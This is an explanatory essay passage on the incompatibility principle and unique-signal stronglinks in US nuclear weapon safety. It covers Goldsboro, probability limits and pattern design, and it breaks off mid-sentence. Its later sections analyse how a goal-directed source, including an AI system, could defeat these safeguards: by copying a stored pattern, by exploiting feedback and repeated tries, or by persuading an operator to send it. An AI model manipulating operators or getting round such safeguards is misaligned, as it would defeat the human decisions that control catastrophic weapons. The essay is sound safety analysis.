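# The incompatibility principle in nuclear weapon safety when the signal source has a goal

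## How a nuclear weapon tells an order from an accident

The incompatibility principle is one of three rules US engineers use to try to keep nuclear weapons from detonating in an accident. It requires that the energy or information that readies a weapon be of a kind that an accident is unlikely to reproduce. Its main application is the unique signal, a fixed sequence of steps that each take one of two values. A safety switch inside the weapon must receive those steps in the right order before it lets arming energy through. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, developed the idea in the early 1970s.

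A nuclear weapon has to work when the president orders its use and do nothing in a fire, a crash or a lightning strike. People in the field call this the "always/never" problem, and the incompatibility principle serves the "never" half. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the two halves conflict because any device that blocks an accidental detonation is also another part that could fail when the order is genuine.

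Until the late 1950s, designers secured the "never" by keeping the nuclear material in a removable capsule, which a crew inserted shortly before use, sometimes on the way to the target. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) gives the example of a bomber that crashed near Albuquerque in 1950. There was no danger of a nuclear explosion, because the nuclear material was not in the bomb. But Cold War alert schedules left little time to insert a capsule. The "sealed-pit" weapons that followed left the factory with the nuclear material already inside the explosives, so their safety depended on switches.

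### The Goldsboro accident

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Two four-megaton hydrogen bombs fell out. One dropped freely and broke apart when it hit the ground. The other came down under its parachute and landed nearly whole.

The bomb whose parachute opened came close to detonating. As the aircraft broke apart, it pulled out safety pins that normally only a person would remove, and the bomb then went through its ordinary arming sequence. But an Arm/Safe switch was still in its "safe" position, and Sandia's investigators concluded in 1961 that this alone had prevented a detonation. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group at George Washington University, has put their declassified reports online.

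When the broken bomb hit the ground, the impact turned the indicator on the same type of switch to "armed", but it also wrecked the contacts that would have had to carry current. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) at first treated this bomb as the one that had come closest to detonating, and its editor corrected the account after hearing from the journalist Eric Schlosser.

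The switch that prevented the explosion worked as designed, so Robert McNamara, who was Secretary of Defense at the time, was a little misleading when he later attributed the escape to "literally the failure of two wires to cross". Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, gave a better reason for alarm in a 1969 memo that Weaver quotes. Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb. The breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three, leaving only a simple low-voltage switch to prevent a four-megaton explosion. On other flights, shorted wires or human error had accidentally put switches of this type in the armed position.

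Some safety devices of the time sensed the conditions of delivery, such as acceleration or air pressure, which designers reasoned a weapon in storage would never meet. But a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft does meet them, and a sturdier switch would not have solved that problem. In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, Donnell (2011) concludes, as Sandia did, that an accidental drop and a deliberate one create essentially the same environment, so the weapon needed a further input to show human intent.

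### One chance in a million

For most of the 1960s, the agencies responsible for nuclear weapons had no common standard for how safe a weapon had to be. Some estimated the chance of a nuclear explosion assuming that an accident had already happened. Others also multiplied by the chance of the accident itself, which made the same weapon look much safer. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to one year or a weapon's whole lifetime.

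Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, on March 14, 1968 to set limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints his wording. In normal storage and operation, the probability may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire, a crash or stray electrical power, the weapon need not work but must stay safe, and the probability may not exceed one in a million per exposure or accident.

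The accident figure is the chance of a nuclear detonation once a crash has happened, so the rarity of crashes doesn't help a designer meet it. US nuclear weapons were involved in 32 recorded accidents between 1950 and 1980. For weapons exactly at Walske's limit, 32 exposures would carry a combined chance of detonation of about 32 in a million.

Walske's limits apply only before the weapon receives its prearming signal, and only if it receives no input other than specified signals, such as those for monitoring. The later Department of Energy version that Donnell reproduces likewise covers the time before the "enabling input signals" arrive. The one-in-a-million figure therefore no longer applies once the weapon has received the right signals, whoever or whatever sent them.

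Nobody can confirm a probability of one in a million by crashing weapons, because it would take too many tests. According to Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, engineers would have to run about 700 tests without a failure to have even 50 percent confidence that a device fails less than once in a thousand times, and the result would hold for only one set of conditions. (0.999 multiplied by itself 700 times is roughly one half.) By the same arithmetic, confirming one in a million would take about 693,000 tests, far more than the number of weapons anyone would build.

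Sandia divided the safety requirement among three subsystems. Two are designed for accidents, and each must fail in fewer than one in a thousand of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that both subsystems fail in the same accident is at most one in a million. The third, which designers do not count on to survive a crash, brings the figure for normal conditions to one in a billion.

This reasoning depends on the two subsystems failing independently. If a single cause, such as an unforeseen kind of crushing, defeated both in one of every 10,000 accidents, the weapon would miss Walske's limit by a factor of a hundred, however good each subsystem was alone. Designers therefore give the subsystems different mechanisms and different signals, and separate them in other ways where they can. Brewer says Sandia *asserts* that a weapon meets the resulting numbers, based on physics, limited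 testing, quality control and expert judgment, so they are reasoned engineering claims rather than measured failure rates.

### Barrier, lock and weak part

This work led to a design approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which Sandia developed in 1972 and which slowly entered the stockpile from 1977. According to the House Armed Services Committee, only about half of US weapons had it in 1990. It combines incompatibility with two other principles, isolation and inoperability.

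*Isolation* means keeping energy physically away from the parts it could activate. The parts essential to a detonation sit inside a barrier, in a space engineers call the exclusion region. Plummer and Greenwood observe that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe, but it would also make the weapon useless, because some energy has to get in for it to work. The barrier therefore has an opening fitted with a *stronglink*, a rugged mechanical switch that blocks arming energy until the switch receives the correct pattern. It must keep blocking through shock, vibration and heat up to a specified level.

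Above that level no barrier can be trusted, because jet fuel burns hot enough, for long enough, to ruin any lock. *Inoperability* means that a necessary part of the weapon, the *weaklink*, fails first, permanently and safely. The weaklink might contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the stronglink fails, so that the weapon no longer works by then. Designers have to be sure that the weaklink always fails before the stronglink. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) compares the pair to an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in the same fire.

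Donnell defines *incompatibility* as "the use of energy or information that will not be duplicated inadvertently." For energy, the principle rules out familiar forms of power. In Wolfgang's example, a designer should not let a common commercial supply voltage operate a safety feature, because a downed power line could then operate it too. For information, the principle leads to the unique signal.

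Sandia's engineers have not always ranked the three principles the same way. Wolfgang calls isolation the first among equals and has the other two support it. Brewer, six years later, starts with incompatibility, arguing that a designer must know what separates intended use from every other stimulus before deciding what to isolate. The order makes little difference for a crash, but it matters more when the doubtful stimulus comes from someone's deliberate act, because the designer must then first define what counts as intended use.

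### Why a sequence, and why a maze

A barrier can protect only what lies behind it, not the wires that lead to the stronglink from outside. The unique signal exists because of those wires, which run through an aircraft or a missile past power supplies, computers and other cables. In a crash, any of these could touch them. Earlier designers had hoped that damage would be harmless, because solder would melt and break the circuit or a short circuit would disable the weapon. When Sandia burned real circuit boards, the results were unpredictable, and some faults made matters worse.

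Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, state that isolating these lines from every electrical source in an accident is impractical. To predict what the wires might carry, engineers would have to test every cable and component of the carrying aircraft under every kind of damage, and repeat the tests after each modification. The alternative was to assume that any input might reach the switch, and to choose a signal that arbitrary input would rarely contain.

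One early proposal was to pick a single electrical waveform and forbid its use in any other device. Sandia dropped this "forbidden format" because nobody could find a waveform that no designer would ever want, and one piece of equipment that happened to produce it would have defeated the scheme. The engineers settled on a sequence of separate events, each one of two types, A or B. An accident may easily produce any single event. The design does not try to prevent this and instead relies on the order of the events for safety.

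Spray and Cooper picture the sequence as a maze with one right and one wrong turn at each step. The traveler cannot go back, and a wrong turn ends the journey. If the pattern were A B B A B, a loose wire that sent only A's would get the first step right and fail at the second. A wire that swung regularly between two contacts, sending A B A B, would fail at the third. In the real device, a wrong input causes lock-up, which means the stronglink jams in its safe position and accepts no further tries. Noise that registers as neither A nor B has no effect.

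The probability of a match depends on the length of the pattern and on how the source of the events tends to behave, and it must be calculated separately. If a match is improbable enough, the equipment between the operator and the stronglink can behave in any way in a crash without endangering the weapon. Spray and Cooper add the condition that this equipment must pass on one event at a time, treat every event alike and store no copy of the pattern.

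Plummer and Greenwood's comparison with a combination lock is helpful but imperfect. A safe keeps thieves out because its owner keeps the combination secret. The pattern of a unique signal is usually fixed and unclassified. It never had to be secret to provide safety, because a fire cannot learn the pattern and then reproduce it.

The stronglink also does not detect the meaning of a signal, only the order of its pulses. Spray and Cooper imagine a crash that connects a voice radio circuit to the switch's wires. The switch would respond only to how long the operator held down the microphone key, so "Yes!" and "No!" could both count as the same short pulse. The weapon is designed on the assumption that a person intentionally sent the correct sequence, because accidents almost never produce it.

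### Signals from people and signals from flight

The two stronglinks in a weapon typically receive their signals from different places. An operator sends the *intent* signal by entering a pattern through a control in the aircraft or launch center. Equipment that senses flight conditions sends the *trajectory* signal, generating or releasing its own pattern when the flight conditions are right. The House Armed Services Committee describes this pairing as standard, with one link closed by operator-coded information and the other by motion appropriate to the weapon's flight.

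The Goldsboro accident shows why designers would not want to rely on flight conditions alone, because a fall can satisfy a sensor without anyone having decided to use the weapon. Spray and Cooper insist that even a trajectory signal must trace back to a human decision, since somebody has to launch or release the weapon before the right conditions can arise. But that link is indirect, and both the launch and the sensed conditions become critical to safety. An intent signal does not depend on the environment, so safety depends entirely on the point where the operator enters the signal.

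Protection has to work differently there. An operator can send the complete pattern only if it exists somewhere, and the pattern's improbability gives no protection against a device that already contains it. Spray and Cooper therefore rely on isolation. They want the pattern kept in an item physically separate from the weapon system until the moment of use. They also call for seals and clear indicators at the console, and add in a footnote that these features serve safety, not security. The features are meant to stop the "friendly fiddler", a bored or careless crew member, rather than "a determined adversary". Deliberate misuse was handled by use control, a separate set of measures such as coded locks and two-person rules.

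An accident is an undirected source. Its output may be random or heavily biased, but is not adjusted to match the pattern. A goal-directed source, which may be a person or an AI system, adjusts what it sends to get the signal accepted. It can copy the sequence, search for it, or persuade someone else to enter it. The argument from elimination had only two explanations for a correct signal, an accident and an authorized order, and showed that an accident was extremely improbable. A goal-directed source is a third explanation, so the improbability of an accident is no longer enough to show that a correct signal came from an authorized order.

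## What the improbability calculation shows

The simplest estimate of an accident's chance of producing a unique signal is (1/2)^24, or about 6 in 100 million. A modern unique signal has 24 events, and this is the chance that 24 tosses of a fair coin would reproduce a given pattern. Spray and Cooper start from the position that accidents are not random, so the Sandia engineers' argument does not fail if accidents are less random than coin tosses.

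Many design choices in an aircraft could push a damaged circuit toward one output or another. Spray and Cooper list the assignment of wires within cables, the choice of materials, the layout of circuit boards and the algorithms in computers. If something crushes a cable, the wires that touch will tend to be the ones an engineer placed side by side. In practice, nobody can find out which way these biases run. Spray and Cooper call such information "unknown and unknowable", and add that this "in no way implies random".

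Designers therefore look for a pattern that an accident is most likely to match when its signals are purely random, like coin tosses. Any bias in the signals should then make a match less likely. They want the design of the pattern to ensure this, without assumptions about how fires and crashes behave. They can show mathematically that it does so for some kinds of bias, but not for all.

### Balancing the events

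Suppose a designer chose a pattern of 23 As followed by one B, and damaged equipment produces events independently, each with probability p of being an A. The chance of a match is then p^23 × (1 − p).

If A and B are equally likely, the chance of the pattern is the familiar 6 in 100 million. But if the damage makes A much more common, so that p is 23/24, the chance rises to about 1.6 percent, more than 260,000 times higher. That chance alone is about 16 times the one-in-a-thousand goal for an accident subsystem.

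Spray and Cooper judge a pattern by this highest value. They believe only that an accident could have the most dangerous bias, not that every accident will.

For a pattern with 12 As and 12 Bs, the chance of a match is p^12 × (1 − p)^12, or p(1 − p) multiplied by itself 12 times. p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1/4, so the highest possible chance is (1/4)^12, or (1/2)^24, which is about 6 in 100 million. A bias in either direction lowers it. If the damage produces an A 60 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 3.7 in 100 million. With the bias that was so dangerous to the first pattern, it falls below 2 in 100 million billion.

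If a source produces events independently and with a constant bias, the probability that it produces a given balanced pattern of 24 events is at most (1/2)^24. Spray and Cooper did not have to assume that A and B are equally likely, because a balanced pattern is most probable when they are.

### Balancing the pairs

Equal numbers of each event type are not enough, because events in an accident may not be independent. A strictly alternating pattern (A B A B...) has 12 of each type, but a wire swinging between two contacts would produce that pattern with certainty if it touched the right one first.

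The remedy is to count pairs of neighboring events as well. A sequence of 24 events contains 23 such pairs, each of which is AA, AB, BA or BB. In a well-designed pattern, three of these occur six times each and the fourth occurs five times. Either event is then about equally likely to be followed by an A or a B. A source that tends to repeat or to alternate will therefore go wrong wherever the pattern does the opposite.

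This second test has a gap too, because a sequence can pass it and still follow a very simple rule. Spray and Cooper give the example of A B B A repeated six times, which has 12 of each event and the best possible balance of pairs. After the first two events, each event is the opposite of the one two places before it. A source that follows this rule and gets the first two events right will get the other 22 right.

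The table gives the highest chance of a match for three 24-event patterns, depending on how many earlier events affect the source's next one. The figures in the second and third columns are for a source that has already got the first one or two events right.

| Pattern | Events independent, constant bias | Next event depends on the last one | Next event depends on the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
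| 23 As, then one B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| A B repeated 12 times | 6 in 100 million | certain | certain |
| A B B A repeated 6 times | 6 in 100 million | 12 in 100 million | certain |

A designer could also balance groups of three events. Cooper, who co-wrote the 1992 report, constructs such a pattern in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (2002). But Sandia never required this, for two reasons. Events can depend on each other in far more ways than through their immediate predecessors, and very thorough balancing tends to produce patterns that a simple electronic circuit can compute.

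Sandia's engineers instead added rules drawn from experience. Natural processes tend to continue once started, so a pattern may not contain more than four identical events in a row. There should not be as many single As as single Bs, or as many double As as double Bs, so that a source would have to treat the two events differently. Long stretches should not recur, either as they are or reversed. Spray and Cooper say that these rules rest on engineering observation and lack the mathematical backing of the balancing rules.

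### Two types of event or four

Twenty-four events of two types and 12 events of four types give the same number of possible patterns, about 17 million. Cooper shows why the shorter signal is still not as good, using an example small enough to work by hand.

The first pattern, A B C D, uses four types of event, and the second, A B B B A B A A, uses two. A source that picks every event at random has a 1/256 chance of producing each pattern.

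We next let each event depend on the one before and look for the source most likely to produce each pattern. In the first pattern, B always follows A, C always follows B and D always follows C. A source that always moves to the next letter matches this pattern if it starts in the right place, which has a probability of 1/4.

In the second pattern, A is followed by B twice and by A once, while B is followed by B twice and by A twice. No single habit reproduces this. The most dangerous source follows an A with a B two-thirds of the time and follows a B with either type equally often. If it starts with A half the time, its chance of a match is

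1/2 × (2/3)^2 × 1/3 × (1/2)^4 = 1/216.

Under this kind of dependence, a source is 54 times more likely to produce the four-type pattern by accident than the two-type pattern, although the two are equally likely when events are independent and each type is equally probable. A short pattern with many types seldom repeats a type, so a source that always follows a given type with the same next type can produce the whole pattern. A longer pattern with only two types repeatedly requires different types to follow the same one, which such a source cannot do.

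The advantage of two event types depends on which signal sources are considered. Curtis Mueller, a Sandia engineer, calculated in the late 1980s how many events a pattern would need to reach a fixed level of protection when each event can depend on the last one. The number fell as the types increased from two to four, then rose as more were added. Cooper's case for two types relies on also considering sources in which each event can depend on the last two, because patterns with more types do much worse against them. Spray and Cooper also favored two types because a third would shorten the signal only slightly and would complicate the mechanical switch.

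### The figure for a modern pattern

For any pattern, Spray and Cooper's formula gives the chance of a match with the most dangerous source whose next event depends only on the last. Such a source follows each type of event with As and Bs in the same proportions as the pattern does. For a pattern with balanced pairs the result is

(6/12)^6 × (6/12)^6 × (6/11)^6 × (5/11)^5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^-7,

or about 12 in 100 million. This is roughly twice the coin-toss figure, mainly because the formula takes the first event as given.

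To allow for other kinds of dependence, Cooper then raises the probability to the power of two-thirds, drawing on earlier studies of such effects. This gives 2.5 × 10^-5, or about one in 40,000. The estimate for a modern pattern therefore ranges from 12 in 100 million to one in 40,000. Even the higher figure is one-fortieth of the one-in-a-thousand goal for the whole subsystem.

The upper end of this range is a judgment, and Cooper calls it a rough guide. The repeated A B B A pattern shows how much judgment is involved. Its pairs are as well balanced as those of a modern pattern, so the formula and the relaxation give both patterns the same two numbers, even though a simple rule produces A B B A with certainty. The range is meaningful only for a pattern that has also passed the other checks, and it covers only the kinds of dependence that someone has thought to examine.

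This helps explain why the signal is as long as it is. Against coin tosses, ten events would be enough to get below one in a thousand. Spray and Cooper settled on 24 because they wanted the risk from the signal to be negligible next to the risk that the hardware itself fails, and because they expected patterns to have weaknesses that nobody had noticed. They allowed for such weaknesses to make a match 100 to 1,000 times more likely. Cooper's relaxation, a factor of 200, falls within that margin. (Switches that can be reset and tried again need longer patterns.)

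If an analyst knows only that the probability of an A at each event lies somewhere between zero and one, then the chance of a match also lies somewhere between zero and one. Cooper also warns against treating every value in that range as equally likely. For 24 independent events, this assumption produces an answer tightly concentrated around 6 in 100 million, which suggests more knowledge than the analyst has. Cooper compares it to tossing two bent coins without knowing how they are bent. The same assumption puts the average chance of two heads at exactly one quarter, but the coins might be so badly bent that they always land heads.

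Ignorance about accidents therefore does not justify a low probability estimate. Any assurance from the signal must come from the design of the pattern and from how its events travel to the switch.

### One event per message

The balancing argument works only if a source has to produce the events one after another. Simple wiring ensures this because a wire carries one pulse at a time and cannot change the order of the pulses. In the mid-1980s it became clear that aircraft would communicate with weapons through digital messages, and a single message had room for all 24 events. Communications engineers were tempted to pack several events into one message for efficiency.

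Stanley Spray, the other author of the 1992 report, explained the danger with an analogy that Cooper retells. Suppose a control point has to send the critical message "Albuquerque" by telephone. Crossed lines may connect other people's conversations to the receiver. Some of those people will mention Albuquerque, and nobody can prevent that or reliably estimate how often it will happen. But if the sender places eleven separate calls and gives one letter in each, a stray mention of the city is no longer enough, because a crossed line would have to deliver the right letter eleven times in a row.

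Cooper makes the same point with a roulette wheel. If the wheel has about 17 million sectors, one for each possible pattern, and is spun once, weighting toward the correct sector could raise the chance of a match to anything up to certainty. If the wheel has only two sectors, A and B, and is spun 24 times, any weighting that makes As more likely makes Bs less likely. When the pattern has 12 of each and the spins are independent, a fair wheel gives the highest chance of a match.

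In September 1989, after a technical review, three Sandia directors put in writing the rule that the 24 events of each intent signal had to be sent one per message. They gave practical reasons in their letter. The rule would limit the number of safety-critical parts and remove the need to analyze how the communication system behaves in an accident.

Spacing the events out can also weaken the links between them. Allan White, a NASA researcher, gives an example in Cooper, Johnston and colleagues' *Unique Signal Mathematical Analysis Task Group FY03 Status Report* (2003). A source repeats its last output nine times out of ten, so the full sequence contains long runs of the same event. But if someone reads only every twentieth output, each reading matches the previous one about 51 percent of the time, which is close to a coin toss.

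The design of the pattern still matters. Cooper and colleagues concede that it is hard to guarantee intervals long and irregular enough to make the events independent, so Sandia requires both measures.

### Patterns that only look random

Standard tests of randomness can help a designer rule out patterns with crude regularities, but a pattern can pass them all and still be easy to produce. Cooper applies several of these tests. One counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same event. A random sequence of 12 As and 12 Bs has 13 runs on average, while a strictly alternating one has 24. Another test measures how closely the sequence resembles a shifted copy of itself.

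To show this, Cooper built a pattern labeled F, for "failing". It has 12 As and 12 Bs, well-balanced pairs and 12 runs, and on the other measures it scores about as well as the patterns in actual use. But only one of its 24 events differs from the output of a *shift register*, a common electronic circuit, with just five memory cells in a row. At each step the contents move along by one cell, and the circuit fills the empty cell by comparing two of the earlier values.

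Engineers use shift registers because the circuits are simple and their output looks random, and the same two properties make them a hazard here. Equipment aboard an aircraft may well contain such circuits, and damage could connect one to the wrong wire or create a similar circuit. The randomness tests did not exclude F, though another of Sandia's rules would have, because F contains five Bs in a row.

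Such a test can therefore justify rejecting a low-scoring pattern, but not trusting a high-scoring one. Mueller compared trusting a high score to killing three cockroaches on the kitchen floor and assuming the house has no more. Sandia's engineers therefore review the surviving patterns themselves, and Cooper reports that they may reject one simply because it makes them uncomfortable. Of about 17 million possible patterns, only several dozen pass the initial screening. Fewer than two dozen are usable, because the patterns in different weapons must also be unlike each other.

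This severe selection does not make an accidental match more likely, because a short circuit can also produce patterns that break Sandia's rules. But a person who knew the rules would have far fewer than 17 million candidates to guess from. The number of possible patterns was meant to measure how unlikely an accident is to produce the signal, not how hard the signal is to guess.

Anna Johnston, a Sandia mathematician, helped Cooper and colleagues by checking seven of the patterns in use against a list of design goals. None met every goal, and she concluded that either better patterns exist or the goals need revising. Cooper's group still considered the risk from shift registers minimal, although it found the patterns less resistant to such processes than Sandia had previously thought.

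### What the calculation takes for granted

No pattern is hard for every possible source to produce. Cooper added together three regular oscillations and reproduced one of the patterns in use exactly. In Cooper and colleagues, White proves the general point using a machine with a separate internal state for each event in the pattern. The machine moves through the states in order and sends the corresponding event at each step, so it can produce any chosen pattern with probability one.

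White concludes that the question makes sense only with a limit on how complicated the source may be, and illustrates this with three repetitions of the A B B A pattern, 12 events in all. If the source has only two internal states, one for each type of event, its chance of a match is at most 1 in 4,096, the same as for coin tosses. With four states arranged in a circle, the source can produce the sequence every time. White admits a weakness in this approach, because the number of states in the mathematical model need not correspond to the size of any physical system. A small piece of damaged equipment might therefore behave like a complicated model.

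For a long, irregular pattern, though, a machine like White's needs about one state per event, arranged in the right order, which amounts to a copy of the pattern. Wreckage is very unlikely to form such a copy by chance, but a person or a program can obtain one by reading the pattern.

The calculation's first premise is that the source does not already hold the pattern. Cooper and colleagues come close to stating this when they describe the correct sequence as "otherwise unavailable to the system". Spray and Cooper's ban on stored copies is meant to keep the premise true.

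The second premise is that the source gets no feedback. The formulas give the chance of a match in a single attempt and don't account for what a source could learn from an earlier one. This premise is reasonable when the source is an accident and the stronglink jams at the first wrong event. It is doubtful when a switch allows repeated tries or when other equipment reports whether an attempt succeeded.

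The third premise is that the source does not adjust its output to the pattern. Spray and Cooper search for the most dangerous source, but only among sources with a fixed bias. They set the bias once, to whatever value is worst for the pattern, and the source keeps it through all 24 events. The premise is easy to miss because this search resembles the way a security analyst imagines an attacker.

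If a source produces an A 60 percent of the time, regardless of which event is correct, its chance of matching a 24-event pattern with equal numbers of As and Bs is about 3.7 in 100 million, which is lower than for coin tosses. If the source instead produces the correct event 60 percent of the time at each step, its chance of a match is 0.6^24, or about 4.7 in a million. That is nearly 130 times higher, although the bias is equally strong.

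A signal source with regular behavior will usually fail to match a well-designed pattern, but only if its output does not depend on which event the stronglink requires next. If a person has read the pattern and wants the switch to open, the probability of the correct event is close to one at every step, so adding more events to the pattern barely reduces the chance of a match.

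## How knowledge, feedback and repeated tries change the odds

The accident calculation assumes a source that lacks the pattern, gets no feedback and does not adjust its output. An imaginary lock, small enough to work through by hand, lets us drop these assumptions one at a time. The lock opens after ten correct steps, each an A or a B. Its owner chose the pattern by tossing a fair coin ten times, so all 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns are equally likely. A wrong step ends the try.

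### Four ways to open a ten-step lock

Suppose a thief who knows nothing about the pattern gets a single try. Any ten steps the thief enters match exactly one of the 1,024 possible patterns, so the chance of opening the lock is 1/1,024. A stuck wire that can send only As has the same chance, and so does a child pressing buttons at random. The thief's goal makes no difference, because no sequence is a better guess than any other.

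If the thief may try as often as necessary, working through a list of the possible sequences without repeating any reduces the average number of tries. The right sequence is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the average is (1 + 1,024)/2 = 512.5 tries. If the thief instead guessed afresh each time, the average would be 1,024.

Next, suppose the lock shows the step at which each try went wrong. Each step has only two choices, so the thief then knows the correct one. On the next try, the thief enters the known steps and continues guessing from there. The thief guesses each of the ten steps exactly once, and each wrong guess adds one try. On average, five of the ten guesses are wrong, so the thief needs 1 + 5 = 6 tries. If all ten are wrong, the thief needs 11.

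A thief who has a copy of the pattern needs one try.

| What the source has | Average tries, 10 steps | Most tries, 10 steps | Average tries, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but repeated guesses | 1,024 | no limit | 1,048,576 |
| A list of failed tries | 512.5 | 1,024 | 524,288.5 |
| The step at which each try failed | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| A copy of the pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the pattern's length makes the search with a list about a thousand times longer. It adds only five tries on average for a thief who can see where each try failed, and none for a thief who has a copy of the pattern.

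The stuck wire would gain nothing from any of this help, because it would keep sending As through a million tries, whatever the lock revealed. A source with a goal will look for a copy, use feedback and keep trying. The goal affects the odds only if it leads the source to gain knowledge, feedback or more tries.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that is consistent with this result. An agent scores zero if it performs the same as a policy that picks every action at random, and one if it performs as well as its abilities allow. For the thief's single blind try, random and best possible performance are both a 1/1,024 chance of success, so the measure cannot score the thief. If the lock reveals errors and allows eleven tries, random performance is about 1 percent and the best possible is certain success, so a goal can be detected from the results.

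*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a related objection to inferring goals from behavior. If a mouse cannot reach the cheese, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. Without further conditions, a behavioral definition would count every agent as goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence. Similarly, one failed blind try at the lock is no evidence about whether anyone meant to open it.

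### Copying a recorded or stored signal

Copying is the easiest way for a source that doesn't know the sequence to open the lock, and even a poor copy greatly improves its odds. If a recording has a 10 percent chance of getting each step wrong, it opens the ten-step lock with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, which is 357 times the chance of opening it by blind guessing.

Sandia engineers Spray and Cooper warn that a complex weapon system may capture and store a signal in ways nobody foresaw. If technicians sent the real pattern through an aircraft's wiring as a test, a copy might still be there when a crew connected a live weapon. Spray and Cooper therefore recommend a separate signal for tests and training that deliberately breaks the rules for a good pattern, so that it does not resemble any real one.

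A copy of the correct pattern stored in the equipment can do harm in two ways. If damage releases it, it becomes a source of that pattern. It can also act as a filter that blocks incorrect patterns, which would otherwise have made the stronglink jam safely. Even error correction, which is normally harmless, can contain a hidden copy. Spray and Cooper describe a table that replaces each unreadable event with the one that should come next, which turns meaningless input into the correct pattern.

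To find such copies, they suggest asking what would have to change if the weapon used a different pattern. Any point between the operator's input device and the stronglink that would need changing contains some knowledge of the current pattern. The test doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, and it works as well for a chip as for a table or a computer program.

Some systems store a scrambled version of the pattern, so the equipment can check an entry without holding the pattern itself. The scrambling must be easy to do and hard to reverse. Cooper concedes that nobody will ever have a complete list of ways to reverse it, and compares the problem to certifying a cipher without knowing every method of breaking it. In an accident, the reverse calculation could arise only by chance, whereas a person or a program can search for it.

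For a stored pattern to be released by accident, a copy has to exist and damage has to happen to connect it to the right wires at the right moment. A goal-directed source needs only the copy, because it can make the connection itself.

### Searching, and what the design rules give away

The size of a search is easiest to express in bits. If N patterns are equally likely, a source needs log2 N bits to identify the right one, so the ten-step lock starts at 10 bits. If the lock reveals each error, the thief gains one bit from every guess at a new step. If it reveals only that a try failed, the thief rules out one pattern in 1,024 and gains about 0.0014 bits.

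Rules that make a pattern safe against accidents also make it easier to guess for anyone who knows them. If the owner of the ten-step lock insists on five As and five Bs, 252 patterns remain. If the owner also balances the pairs of neighboring steps as evenly as possible, 120 remain. A thief who knows both rules needs 60.5 tries on average, compared with 512.5 for a thief who knows neither.

Sandia's rules have a much larger effect. A source that searches all sequences of 24 events starts with 24 bits of uncertainty. Requiring 12 events of each type leaves 2.7 million sequences, or 21.4 bits. Spray and Cooper report that hundreds of patterns meet the numerical rules, which is less than 10 bits. A source that can work out the final set of fewer than two dozen patterns has under 5 bits of uncertainty. Its chance of being right with a single guess is at least 1 in 23, about 730,000 times the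 chance of a blind guess.

This figure could be too low or too high. Sandia's engineers reject some patterns on instinct, so a person with only the written rules might end up with a longer list. But a person who can read the right pattern has no uncertainty. Designers of secret keys avoid giving hints about a key by drawing it at random, which Sandia had no reason to do with its patterns.

This narrowing cannot normally raise an accident's chance of a match, but Cooper reports a partial exception that Curtis Mueller worked out. Some electronic systems tend to produce equal numbers of two values. If a damaged system produced only sequences with 12 As and 12 Bs, all equally likely, its chance of a match would be about six times higher than with coin tosses.

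Shortcuts for the operator can also make the signal easier to guess. Cooper describes a design in which five keystrokes stood for 48 events. Its designers meant to preserve the protection of 48 separate two-way choices, but the software ignored most of the differences between keys, so one in 32 possible entries would have worked. This reduced the protection from 48 bits to five, and the software's complexity hid the loss.

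Repeated tries also use up bits. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent tries succeeds is roughly N × p, as long as that product is small. A million tries therefore cancel about 20 bits. Spray and Cooper conclude that a switch that can be reset and retried can only delay an accidental match, not prevent it. They assumed that a fault might operate such a switch as fast as possible for 30 days, and wanted a pattern long enough to make a match unlikely even then. One early resettable switch had a pattern of 47 events.

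The extra length helps against a source that spreads its tries over all possible sequences, but it does little against a source with a short list of candidates, because each candidate still takes only one try.

### Sending by someone who already knows

An operator who knows the pattern doesn't have to copy it or search for it and needs only one try, so neither the length of the pattern nor the number of tries matters. A basic premise of Spray and Cooper's design is that once someone inserts the unique signal at the console, that safety subsystem immediately stops protecting against accidents. The equipment between the console and the stronglink cannot hold the signal back.

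A thief has to get a pattern before copying it, and a guard or a locked safe may prevent that. An authorized operator has access to the pattern as part of the job. The remaining protections are the operator's own decision and any other people or devices that can block it.

A source that cannot obtain the pattern may still be able to persuade or trick an operator into sending it. The source then needs to know only who can send the pattern and what would convince that person, and a calculation about sequences of As and Bs does not account for either.

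A correct signal is strong evidence against an accident, but it does not distinguish an authorized operator from an impostor who knows the pattern. Suppose a given accident would produce the pattern with a probability of one in ten million, while the operator and the impostor would each produce it almost every time. When the correct signal arrives, the odds in favor of the operator over the accident rise by a factor of about ten million, but the odds in favor of the operator over the impostor stay the same as before the signal.

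### Selection without an agent

Feedback and repeated tries can defeat a lock even when nobody is trying to open it. Cooper shows this with an indicator that tells an operator whether a pattern is correct. Some systems check each entry before it goes to the stronglink and return the result as a single bit, so the operator can correct a mistake.

Suppose damaged equipment feeds random sequences into this check, one after another. Another fault happens to connect the indicator to the path beyond it, so a sequence reaches the stronglink only if the indicator reads "correct". Incorrect sequences never reach the stronglink, so they never jam it.

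Cooper assumes that each check takes 20 milliseconds, a very rough estimate from component designers. That allows about 130 million tries in a month, nearly eight times the number of possible 24-event sequences. If the inputs are purely random, the chance of matching a single pattern at least once is therefore about 99.96 percent. Cooper also estimates the risk at about 1.

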